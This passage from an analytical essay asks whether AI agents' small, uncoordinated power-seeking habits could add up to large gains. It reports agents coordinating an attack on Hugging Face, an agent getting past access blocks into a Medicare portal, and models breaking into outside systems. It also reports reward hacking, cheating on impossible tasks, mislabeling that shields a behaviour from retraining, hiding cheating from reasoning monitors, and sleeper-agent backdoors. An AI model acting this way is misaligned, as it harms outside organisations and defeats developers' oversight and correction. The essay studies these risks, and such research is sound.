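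An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't have done this. Many agents wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective", and some saw general capabilities as useful for the whole group. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain their willingness to help. If so, a habit of cooperation that is harmless in an approved team contributed to an attack.

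Agents also treated other agents' participation as a reason to join the attack. One agent recognized that the attack went beyond its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly took part. In a scan of about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did so.

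Restraint also spread on the board, though much less often. One agent asked the others whether it should email a real researcher to request access to data. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent obeyed. One agent recognized the activity as malicious and decided by itself to stay out. If agents do copy one another, the effect depends on which behavior they see first and most often, and on this board they mostly saw cheating.

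### What the attack shows about the aggregation claim

None of the motives in the table is a wish for lasting power. The agents wanted to pass a test, and partly to help others pass it, and together they gained access to another company's databases and private code. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The incident shows that a narrow motive can produce a large gain in power when many instances share it, and that a group can form around the motive without anyone planning the group.

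But the agents did plan once they had met: they had coordinators, divided the work and reasoned about how each step might help. So the attack is stronger evidence that gains can combine across runs than that unconnected heuristics can add up to the same result. The agents' goals were also unusually alike, because so many of them had impossible tasks in the same test. Agents doing unrelated jobs for different companies would have less reason to work on the same problem.

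The benefits did pass to agents outside the original group. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's software server, and used them to regain administrator access. They didn't need to repeat the earlier work or contact the agents that had done it. This later episode is closer to the aggregation claim because it depended on what the earlier agents left behind, not on an agreement between the two groups. OpenAI has since shut down the main model and paused some of its other training.

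Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the board, so their data can't show how much communication mattered. A useful comparison would be agents from the same tests that never found it. If almost none of those agents attacked anything outside their test environment, communication made most of the difference. If many did, copies that respond alike could do considerable harm without communicating.

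## Organisms and organizations that gained power without a common plan

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a message board and coordinators. Biologists and historians have described large gains in power that seem to have needed less coordination than that, or none. Such cases can show that part of the aggregation claim has held in some settings. Whether it would hold for AI agents depends on what pushed the local actions in one direction and what kept the gains in place.

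### Bacteria that climb a gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can't steer toward food. It swims in a nearly straight line (a run), tumbles on the spot, and sets off in a new direction. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown built a microscope that automatically followed single cells in three dimensions. Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reproduces the track of one cell that made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at an average speed of 21.2 micrometers per second. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* gives average durations of about one second for runs and a tenth of a second for tumbles. The average turn is 68 degrees, compared with 90 if the new direction were completely random.

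In uniform surroundings, the cell wanders. In a gradient of an attractive chemical, runs that happen to head up the gradient last longer, while runs that head down it last about as long as they would with no gradient. Berg and Brown found this, and *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* later reproduced it in simulation. Studies of many cells found that upward runs last about 1.5 times as long as downward ones. But *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium*, which followed 23 single cells of a related species, found a smaller average difference and none in some cells.

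Berg (1988) explains in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* that a bacterium compares the concentration of food over the past second with that over the previous three seconds, and swims longer before tumbling if the concentration has risen. The cell doesn't sense which direction the food is in. When Brown and Berg (1974) raised the concentration everywhere at once, the cells made longer runs in every direction. They move toward food when they follow this rule in a place where the concentration rises in one direction.

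Berg reports a simulation of the biased random walk described earlier, with 100 cells followed for ten minutes each. The cells drifted up the gradient at an average of 1.7 micrometers per second, about 8 percent of their swimming speed. A cell's random scatter along one line after $t$ seconds is about $\sqrt{2Dt}$, where $D$, the rate at which cells spread out, is about 500 square micrometers per second. After ten seconds the drift is 17 micrometers and the scatter is 100, so the cell's position gives almost no information about where the food is. The two are equal after about six minutes. After an hour, if the gradient extends that far, the cell has climbed about 6 millimeters, with a scatter of about 2.

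Lecuit also presents Julius Adler's 1969 experiments on what the cell responds to. Adler used mutant bacteria that lacked the enzymes for digesting the sugar galactose, and they still swam strongly toward it. Normal cells swam toward the amino acid serine but ignored pyruvate, which they make from serine and readily use for energy. So the cells respond to a cue and not to the benefit that usually comes with it. An agent that took extra access even when the access was useless would be doing something similar.

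The comparison with AI agents fails in two ways. Natural selection gave the cell receptors for particular substances and tuned its memory to the length of its runs, but nobody has shown that training tunes agents to seek access nearly as precisely. The cell also keeps its position automatically after each run, and all its progress adds up along one line, while agents' gains are often temporary and scattered across unrelated systems.

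### Argentine ants

Ant colonies have no central control. Argentine ants lay scent trails as they move, and *Fast and Flexible* describes how they recruit workers from existing trails nearby to new food. Workers from different nests commonly fight in their native South America, but in the places they have invaded, they mix freely between nests over enormous areas, forming what biologists call supercolonies.

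Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, collected ants from 33 sites along 6,004 kilometers of the southern European coast. For every pair of sites, they put one worker from each in a small vial for ten minutes. In 98 percent of the trials, the ants either fought hard or showed no hostility at all. The sites fell into two supercolonies, one with three sites in eastern Spain and another that covered the rest, from Italy to the Atlantic coast of Spain. Workers from the same supercolony never fought, however far apart their nests. When workers from different supercolonies met, an ant died in 235 of 241 trials. The pattern was the same after 18 months in the laboratory, by which time every worker had hatched there, so the ants mostly inherit the cues they use to recognize each other.

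Giraud and colleagues suggest that tolerance spread because it gave colonies a local advantage. Ants that reached a new continent had left their parasites and competitors behind, so their nests became crowded and neighbors met more often. Colonies with the most common recognition cues fought less than colonies with rare cues, so they could raise more workers, and the rare cues disappeared. A supercolony could form this way without any nest gaining from a larger alliance.

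The rival explanation was that a few founding queens had brought too little genetic variety for the ants to tell each other apart. But the European ants had lost only 28 percent of the variants that the researchers examined, which implies at least six to thirteen founding queens. Three years later, Jaquiery, Vogel and Keller (2005) wrote that the selection hypothesis had yet to be tested. Then Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006), in *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant*, reported supercolonies in the native range as well. The invasion may therefore have enlarged a kind of society that already existed, in which case selection after arrival would explain less.

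The effect on other species is less disputed. According to earlier studies cited in *Impact of the Invasive Argentine Ant in Citrus Agroecosystems*, the number of native ants in invaded areas can fall by more than 90 percent. Argentine ants make this large gain at other species' expense through workers that follow trails and don't fight their neighbors.

People did much of the spreading, though, by carrying the ants along in trade. On the ground the ants advance about 150 meters a year, according to *Undesirable dispersal via a river pathway of a single Argentine ant supercolony*. They would need 40,000 years to cover 6,000 kilometers that way, and they reached Europe roughly a century before the survey. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* reports that the dominant Argentine ant supercolonies of Europe, Japan and California don't fight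 one another and probably descend from a single introduction. People also spread AI agents, since companies copy a model and install it in new places without the model having to do anything.

Ants throughout the 6,000-kilometer supercolony tolerate one another, but only neighboring nests cooperate, because a nest in Italy can't send workers to one in Spain. Copies of one model at unrelated companies are in much the same position, since they could cooperate but have no contact.

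Ant colonies also differ from AI agents in how they grow. Ants turn captured food into more ants, which capture more food, but an agent's extra access produces more agents only if an agent or a person uses it to launch them. Ants also cooperate only with ants that carry the right scent. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* found that ants from different supercolonies stayed highly aggressive toward each other even when they ate the same food. In the Hugging Face attack, copies of two different OpenAI models worked together, so agents may have fewer barriers to cooperation than ants do.

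### Annexation on the British frontier

In *The Expansion of England* (1883), the historian John Robert Seeley wrote that the British seemed to have conquered and peopled half the world "in a fit of absence of mind." He was complaining that the British public and its historians paid too little attention to the empire, so the phrase is weak evidence about how officials made decisions.

John S. Galbraith's article on the "turbulent frontier" (1960) proposes a mechanism by which the British Empire could expand without a common plan. Governments in London usually wanted to avoid the cost of new territory, and in 1784 Parliament declared schemes of conquest in India repugnant to the wish, honor and policy of the nation. But governors in India, Malaya and South Africa had to keep order and protect trade, and they had wide discretion because a letter to India and its reply could take a year or more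 by sail. When raids or a neighbor's civil war disturbed the border, a governor could often quiet it by taking control of the land on the other side. The colony then had new neighbors, some of them at least as unstable as the previous ones.

A governor could follow this rule without planning to build an empire. The rule also has no natural stopping point, because every annexation creates another border.

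South Africa shows both the pressure to expand and London's power to resist it. In 1835, after a war with the Xhosa, Governor Benjamin D'Urban annexed land beyond the eastern border of the Cape Colony. The colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, made him give it up. But the border remained as troubled as before, and in 1847 another governor, Harry Smith, responded by annexing much of the same land again. The next year he added the territory between the Orange and Vaal rivers, which Britain abandoned in 1854.

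Other historians see a deliberate policy. John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson argued in *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953) that Britain consistently aimed to secure markets and influence through the 19th century, by informal means if possible and by annexation when necessary. They pointed out that in the ten years after 1841, which others had called a period of indifference to empire, Britain took over New Zealand, the Gold Coast, Labuan, Natal, Punjab, Sind and Hong Kong. Peter Cain and Anthony Hopkins, in *British Imperialism* (1993), trace much of the expansion to the interests of London's financiers, who shared schools, clubs and family ties with the officials who made policy.

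Galbraith's account explains why particular annexations happened when they did, often against instructions, better than it explains why so many lasted. Ministers in London could reverse annexations and sometimes did, so the ones that remained were partly their choice. Governors annexed more territory than anyone had planned, and ministers with fairly steady interests decided what to keep. The empire is therefore a poor example of power that grew with no common purpose at all.

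Unlike heuristics, the governors knew they were acquiring territory, and many hoped to be admired for it. Their gains all went to the same state, and taxes from conquered parts of India helped pay for the armies that conquered other parts. Agents that work for unrelated companies have no such shared treasury.

### Government offices

The historian C. Northcote Parkinson published a satirical essay in *The Economist* in 1955 about why government offices grow. His main example was the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy.

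| Royal Navy | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships in service | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and sailors | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

He found similar growth at the Colonial Office, whose staff rose from 372 in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954 while the empire it administered shrank.

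In Parkinson's explanation, a department can grow without any of its officials wanting it to. An official who feels overworked asks for two subordinates, because sharing the job with an equal would create a rival for promotion. In time each subordinate feels overworked too and gets two subordinates. Seven people then do what one did before, and all of them are busy because they draft, check and correct one another's papers.

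The figures show growth but not its cause. Parkinson chose two offices that suited his joke, and the number of warships is a crude measure of the Admiralty's work. The Colonial Office also took on new duties when Parliament began to fund economic development in the colonies on a larger scale in 1940.

William Niskanen turned the idea into a formal model in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget, and that the legislature that pays for it doesn't know its true costs. Suppose the legislature would pay at most $aQ-bQ^2$ for $Q$ units of a service that costs $cQ+dQ^2$ to provide. The best output is the one where an extra unit is worth exactly what it costs:

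$$a-2bQ=c+2dQ \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q=\frac{a-c}{2(b+d)}$$

The bureau keeps expanding until its budget only just covers its costs:

$$aQ-bQ^2=cQ+dQ^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q=\frac{a-c}{b+d}$$

That is twice the best output, and the legislature ends up paying as much as the whole service is worth to it. If the legislature would stop valuing extra units before that point, the bureau stops there instead. Each bureau in this model has something like a unified drive for money. The bureaus don't coordinate, but the government as a whole becomes too large.

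The evidence supports only part of the budget-maximizing model. Officials do usually ask for more money, but the tests collected in André Blais and Stéphane Dion's *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991) found little sign that larger budgets bring them better pay or careers, which was supposed to be their reason for asking. Patrick Dunleavy argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials gain little from a larger total budget, most of which passes through to contractors or the public, and would rather do interesting policy work in a small, prestigious office. His account fits the British reforms that began in 1988, when senior civil servants went along with moving much routine work from their departments to separate agencies.

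*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) by Robert Higgs, the best-known account of how government growth persists, argues that the US government takes on new powers in a war or depression and gives up only some of them afterward, partly because people get used to them. The ratchet effect on federal spending was small after the Second World War. Spending rose from about 10 percent of national output in 1940 to more than 40 percent at the height of the war, then fell to about 12 percent by 1948. The changes that lasted were less visible in the budget, such as the system introduced in 1943 by which employers deduct income tax from wages. Much of the later growth in spending came from pensions and health care, which Congress approved deliberately.

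Offices resemble AI agents more closely than ants or governors do, because they consist of many workers who handle whatever reaches their desks. Adding a position, like granting an agent another permission, often solves somebody's immediate problem. But somebody eventually has to justify a clerk's salary, whereas an unused login key costs nothing to keep and won't show up in a budget review.

### Routines inside a firm

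Niskanen's bureau behaves as if one person ran it, but Richard Cyert and James March describe organizations that don't in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). The sales department tries to meet a sales target, and the production department tries to keep production steady. Nobody works out how the two goals fit together, and managers attend to each one only when it causes trouble. Employees mostly follow standard procedures. When a result falls short of a target, they look for a solution close to the symptom and stop at the first one that is good enough.

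Cyert and March tested how well such rules explained a real firm by studying a department store. For one kind of product, the buyer set the regular price by dividing the cost by 0.6 and moving to the nearest price that ended in 95 cents, so an item that cost $6 sold for $9.95. A computer program with rules like this predicted 188 of 197 prices to the cent. Nobody in the department had to calculate the most profitable price.

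This resembles the chain of small repairs in the order summary example. But the store's rules helped the store because people had chosen and adjusted them for that purpose. If the markup had lost money, managers would have noticed and changed it. A firm's routines gain it market share in much the same way, because they operate in a company with owners, accounts and a measure of success.

Routines can also keep a firm from adapting. Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti (2000) studied Polaroid, which had built strong digital imaging technology by the early 1990s. Its managers were used to making money from film and were slow to accept a business that had to profit from the camera itself. Polaroid filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

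### Growth that stalled or collapsed

The Argentine ant shows why a case should not be judged too early. Researchers had predicted that it would cost New Zealand up to 68 million dollars a year. *Populations of invasive ants die out naturally* (2011) reports that large infestations there disappeared 10 to 20 years after they arrived, without human help. *Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants* found that populations survived for 14.1 years on average, and that in Auckland the ant communities in formerly invaded places looked no different from those in places the species had never reached. About 40 percent of the populations at 150 sites had vanished, and many others had shrunk.

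It is still unclear why the ants collapsed. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg (2022), in *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, offer one explanation, based on a simulated food web into which new species keep arriving. Species that feed too aggressively wipe out their best food sources, survive for a while on poorer ones, and then die out when something else changes, such as the arrival of a disease. If this applies to the ants, their early success would have contributed to their decline. The explanation gives little reassurance about AI agents, because using access rights doesn't deplete them, although heavy use can bring down a server, as it did at OpenAI.

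Supercolonies may also be inherently unstable. Their workers raise young that are not their relatives, so a mutation that made larvae grow into queens instead of workers could spread at the rest of the colony's expense. Giraud and colleagues therefore suggest that the arrangement may be "doomed to failure". Only 15 to 20 of the 12,643 known ant species form supercolonies, according to ScienceNordic's *Ants in supercolonies defy evolution*, yet five of them are on a list of the 100 invasive species that do the most harm to biodiversity. That list alone would make supercolonies seem very successful, even though they are very rare among ants. They may be rare because they seldom form or because they seldom last, and a count of living species can't distinguish the two.

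Research on government agencies has had the same problem. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 US federal organizations that existed in 1923 (85 percent) still existed fifty years later. But his method undercounted closures because it left out agencies created after 1923 and closed before 1973. David Lewis (2002) counted every agency created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62 percent had ended. Some agencies ended with the help of their own leaders. Alfred Kahn, who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board in the late 1970s, campaigned for the airline deregulation that led to its abolition, which is the opposite of what Niskanen's model predicts. The Colonial Office, whose growth Parkinson had mocked, stopped being a separate department in 1966.

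The cases in this section are biased toward success. Bacteria, ants and the British Empire come to mind because they succeeded on a large scale. Governors who left an unsettled border alone and clerks who handled the extra work themselves are much harder to find in the historical record. So these cases show that uncoordinated actions can produce large gains, but not how often they do. Estimating that would require a sample chosen without regard to outcome, such as all the colonial borders in one decade or all the offices that one law created.

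### What the lasting gains had in common

In every case that lasted, something preserved the gains between one action and the next. A bacterium stays where its last run ended, and ants stay in the nests they have built. Garrisons held annexed land, and government posts remained after their occupants retired.

In most of the cases, some process also favored the units that gained the most. Natural selection favored such bacteria and perhaps, after the invasion, the tolerant ants. In offices, promotion may have rewarded people with more subordinates, though the weak link between budgets and careers is evidence against this.

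A common beneficiary mattered in the human cases. The Crown kept what its governors took, and the store's owners kept the profit from its pricing rule. Bacteria don't need a common beneficiary, because each cell eats what it finds. In the ant supercolonies, the benefits go to unrelated nestmates, so biologists expect the supercolonies to break down.

AI agents have the first of these features, since stored credentials and standing permissions can last for years. They have the second in a weaker form, because training and customers' choices select for finished work rather than for access itself. Developers can also change what training rewards far faster than natural selection can change a species.

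The third is the hardest to judge. Agents at different companies don't pool what they take, but each company benefits from the work that its agents' improper access makes possible. Like ministers who kept profitable annexations, its managers may have a reason to leave the access in place, even if none of them would have approved it beforehand.

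## Whether such behavior is easy to correct

A company's managers may tolerate improper access, but a model's developer can correct it in ways that ministers in London could not. The developer can record everything its agents do on its own systems, and one round of retraining changes every copy of the model at once. Critics of the aggregation claim can therefore argue that the misbehavior it describes is the easiest kind to fix.

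Frequent misbehavior gives developers plenty of examples to train on. At the *SysAdmin* rate of 1.4 percent, a million runs would contain about 14,000. The behavior is also clumsy. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal its actions in the four break-ins during cybersecurity evaluations. And because a heuristic has no aim to protect, punishing the action should make it rarer, whereas an AI with a unified drive for power might understand that it was being trained and behave well until training ended.

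Gains in power must be frequent to add up, which makes them easier for developers to notice, but a behavior can happen often in total and still be too rare to show up in tests. The middle estimate from OpenAI's alerts is one power-related action in 330,000 runs. At that rate, a billion runs would contain about 3,000 such actions. A developer would need about a million test runs without one to show that the rate was lower.

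A model can also resist correction without planning strategically. In the labeling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, some Claude models gave wrong labels that would have protected a behavior from retraining, though only in a narrow context.

To correct a behavior, somebody has to notice it, find its cause, retrain the model or restrict what it can do, and check that the change worked.

### How long companies took to notice

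On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered nonpublic parts of the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to the AI Incident Database, it reportedly got past repeated access blocks, and Australian officials said it wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI says the agent saw no personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach in August but told the government only on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened, in an email to a publicly listed address.

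Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing on October 6. He said the company had waited so that it could understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

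Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the earliest of the three break-ins happened in April, but the company didn't find it until July. It acted quickly once it began its review on July 23. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day, found all three incidents the next day and began notifying the affected organizations on July 27. The two organizations it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

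| Behavior in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer found it | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | January | August | Notified the affected party |
| Claude Mythos Preview learns to game its rewards | February | Within about three days of training | Returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training tasks |
| Three Claude models break into outside systems | From April | July 24 | Stopped cyber evaluations and notified the organizations |
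| An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | June 18 | August | Notified the government on September 10 |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | About a week later | Restricted tool use at once and paused some training for two weeks |

iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports the delay in the Hugging Face case, citing people familiar with the investigation. That attack was conspicuous, and it led to the discovery of several incidents that weren't. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its training after the attack, and Anthropic began its own review two days after OpenAI disclosed it. Without the attack, the other incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

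People who notice such behavior also have to act on it. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to disclose an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, until Reuters wrote about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks.

Even a quick response can come too late to prevent harm. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, PyPI's security systems removed it within an hour. By then 15 outside machines had installed it, and the model had used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

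Both companies have since built faster monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would cut the delay from weeks to about an hour, but only for behavior the system flags as worrying.

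Anthropic tested that kind of recognition on its own incidents. Its new live monitors, which block attempts to leave a test environment, caught them reliably. Another new monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. But the same monitor caught another model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it caused. Either kind of monitor would have less evidence of a small gain in power that looks like ordinary work.

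### Finding the cause

Anthropic's first diagnosis was partly wrong. In July it described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It was also cautiously optimistic because the most recent of the three models had stopped its attack when it realized the target was real. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When its researchers reran the most recent model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again in only about 5 percent of attempts, which showed that its earlier good behavior had been mostly luck.

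The investigation found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it identified a decision that probably made it worse. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. The first practiced on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The second skipped those tasks, and its training also penalized unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now believes removing the tasks was a mistake.

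This weakens the argument that commercial pressure will fix such behavior. Customers dislike agents that delete their files, but they also dislike agents that stop and ask. A model that gives up when it lacks permission can look lazy, even though that restraint would prevent many improper gains.

### Training against known failures

When developers know which behavior they want to remove, training often works, and AI can now do much of the work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated agent that reduced several failures in language models with little human help, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

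They gave the task to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and studied ten failures, including deception, reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the task intended) and power-seeking. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, sent it to a separate evaluator and used the score to choose its next method. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy behavior from a stronger model.

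On each benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining safety gap that the method closed:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved.

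Across the ten failures, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. On deception they averaged 85 percent, compared with 20 percent for methods that experienced researchers proposed. That comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

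The result for power-seeking is relevant but narrow. The model had about 3 billion parameters, and two of its three training benchmarks came from a collection of text adventure games in which players can gain power by harmful means. The unseen benchmark was other games from the same collection. Success there shows that a fix can carry over to new stories, but it is weaker evidence that the fix would carry over to an agent with an administrator's password. The researchers also ran simulated conversations designed to provoke each failure, and the trained models did better on almost all of them.

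A further experiment used a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. With about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. If this result holds up, correction could require very few resources.

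Chen and colleagues also found that tuning on a single benchmark didn't produce a fix that generalized. The small models' ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general ability didn't catch these drops because its samples were too small to rule out chance. Correcting one failure can also worsen another. The agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score, though none of those attempts became a reported result.

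Two limits matter most for the aggregation claim. The agents need a benchmark to work against, and no benchmark exists for a behavior that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training most likely to create acquisitive habits.

### How far a fix spreads

Some experiments suggest that narrow training can change a model's behavior broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar result in a model trained on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. That model became willing to break out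 of simulated test environments, tamper with its own reward and give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

If bad habits spread this way, good ones might too. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model that narrow training had corrupted. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, accepts the original finding as minor good news for today's models. If light training can make a model behave well, it can just as easily make it behave badly, and the model may profess good values in one context and act against them in another.

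A correction can be context-bound, like the habit it is meant to remove. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in many other ways. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training fixed this.

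Training can also hide a behavior. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) taught models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws if it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove these behaviors. In a related test, the researchers searched for prompts that drew out a planted behavior without its trigger, then trained the model not to misbehave on them. The model learned to recognize the real trigger more precisely, so it looked safe on the test prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Because the researchers planted the behaviors, these experiments don't show how often such behavior arises by accident.

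In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found a more natural way for training to hide misbehavior. They penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed that it intended to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because the penalty lowers the score of runs that mention cheating, so training favors runs that cheat silently. This is why Anthropic was concerned to discover, by spring 2026, that it had accidentally trained on its models' reasoning in a fraction of runs.

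Rewards for good behavior can go wrong in a similar way. During the training of Mythos Preview, a reward meant to encourage honesty led the model to add too many disclaimers. Anthropic caught this within days, and the problem was one of the reasons for the February rollback.

Developers can also restrict an agent instead of retraining it. Instructions are the weakest kind of restriction. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's attack and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90 percent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if three more of its own turns came in between. Blocking actions is more dependable. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions, and although the model often tried to get around a block, its attempts were simple. But auto mode would have blocked only 7 percent of the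 actions in another incident, because those actions looked too much like the assigned exercise.

### Checking newer models

Anthropic built simulations of its incidents and tested successive models in them. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs of one simulated hacking exercise, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In a second set of tasks, which models couldn't complete without probing the limits of their test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

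The improvement looks smaller over a longer period. Opus 4.6 and 4.7, from earlier in the year, had rates of 21 and 22 percent in the hacking exercise, so the newer models did better than Mythos 5 but no better than these two. The simulations also try to provoke misbehavior, and the newer models took severe actions only after correctly stating that their environment was fake. We can't infer from these rates how often the models would do the same in real use.

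In forecasts for Redwood Research published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that the problems would greatly improve within a year at 70 percent, and the chance that they would be virtually eliminated at about 45 percent. He counted it as great improvement even if the problems merely stopped being among the main obstacles to using the models. Both figures apply to tasks as close to future models' limits as his tasks were to the limits of the models he was using then. An older model's failures on its hardest tasks could therefore disappear while a newer model fails in the same way on harder ones.

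He expects companies to fix the failures that are easy to notice and measure, but is skeptical that commercial incentives alone will fix the rest. He points out that Mythos Preview cheated on about 20 percent of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to, much like its predecessors, although he guesses that Anthropic was trying to reduce this. He also worries that if companies keep the training methods whose models behave best in use, they may favor models that still cheat in training but don't show it afterward.

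His forecast is encouraging for the habits that annoy users most. It is less informative about small improper gains, which he had seen only occasionally and which a user may never notice.

### When correction keeps up with use

Whether correction keeps up depends on how fast use grows, how much each new model improves, and how many new bad habits it brings. Suppose a model oversteps at a rate of $p$ per run. Before the next model, developers remove a fraction $f$ of this behavior, but the new model adds new habits at a rate of $n$. The next model's rate is then

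$$p'=(1-f)p+n$$

If use grows by a factor of $g$ between models and no new habits appear, the number of oversteps falls only if developers remove a fraction $f > 1-1/g$ of the behavior. If use triples, they must remove more than two thirds. A drop from 82 to 33 percent, as in Anthropic's simulation, is a reduction of about 60 percent, which is enough only if use grows less than about 2.5-fold.

Over the longer term, new habits keep the rate from falling to zero. If $n$ stays the same from one model to the next, the rate settles at $n/f$. With $n$ at one in a million and developers removing 90 percent of old behavior each time, it settles at about 1.1 in a million, and from then on the number of oversteps grows as fast as use. Developers can keep the total down only if each model brings fewer new habits than the last, or if they catch the actions as they happen.

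In spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and the people who reviewed flagged tasks couldn't keep up. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as faulty. After the July incidents, it paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and on August 18 it was still holding back its largest planned run. These pauses show that companies can stop adding problems while they catch up. But the pauses covered training and internal work, so customers' use of released models could keep growing.

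The delay before anyone notices the behavior matters, whatever the size of the fix. The company in the earlier stock-and-flow example gained 10 improper rights a day. If it took twelve weeks to notice, the same time the Australian government waited to hear about Medicare, it would have 840 improper rights, and retraining the model would not remove any of them.

Automated monitoring is the most promising answer because it can grow with use. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. Ten times as many runs would need about ten times as much monitoring. A company can buy that, but it can't easily hire ten times as many reviewers. The same approach could work at a customer's company, but the customer would have to pay for it. Somebody there would also have to act on the alerts, because the developer that retrains the model usually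 can't reach the server where an agent left its login key.

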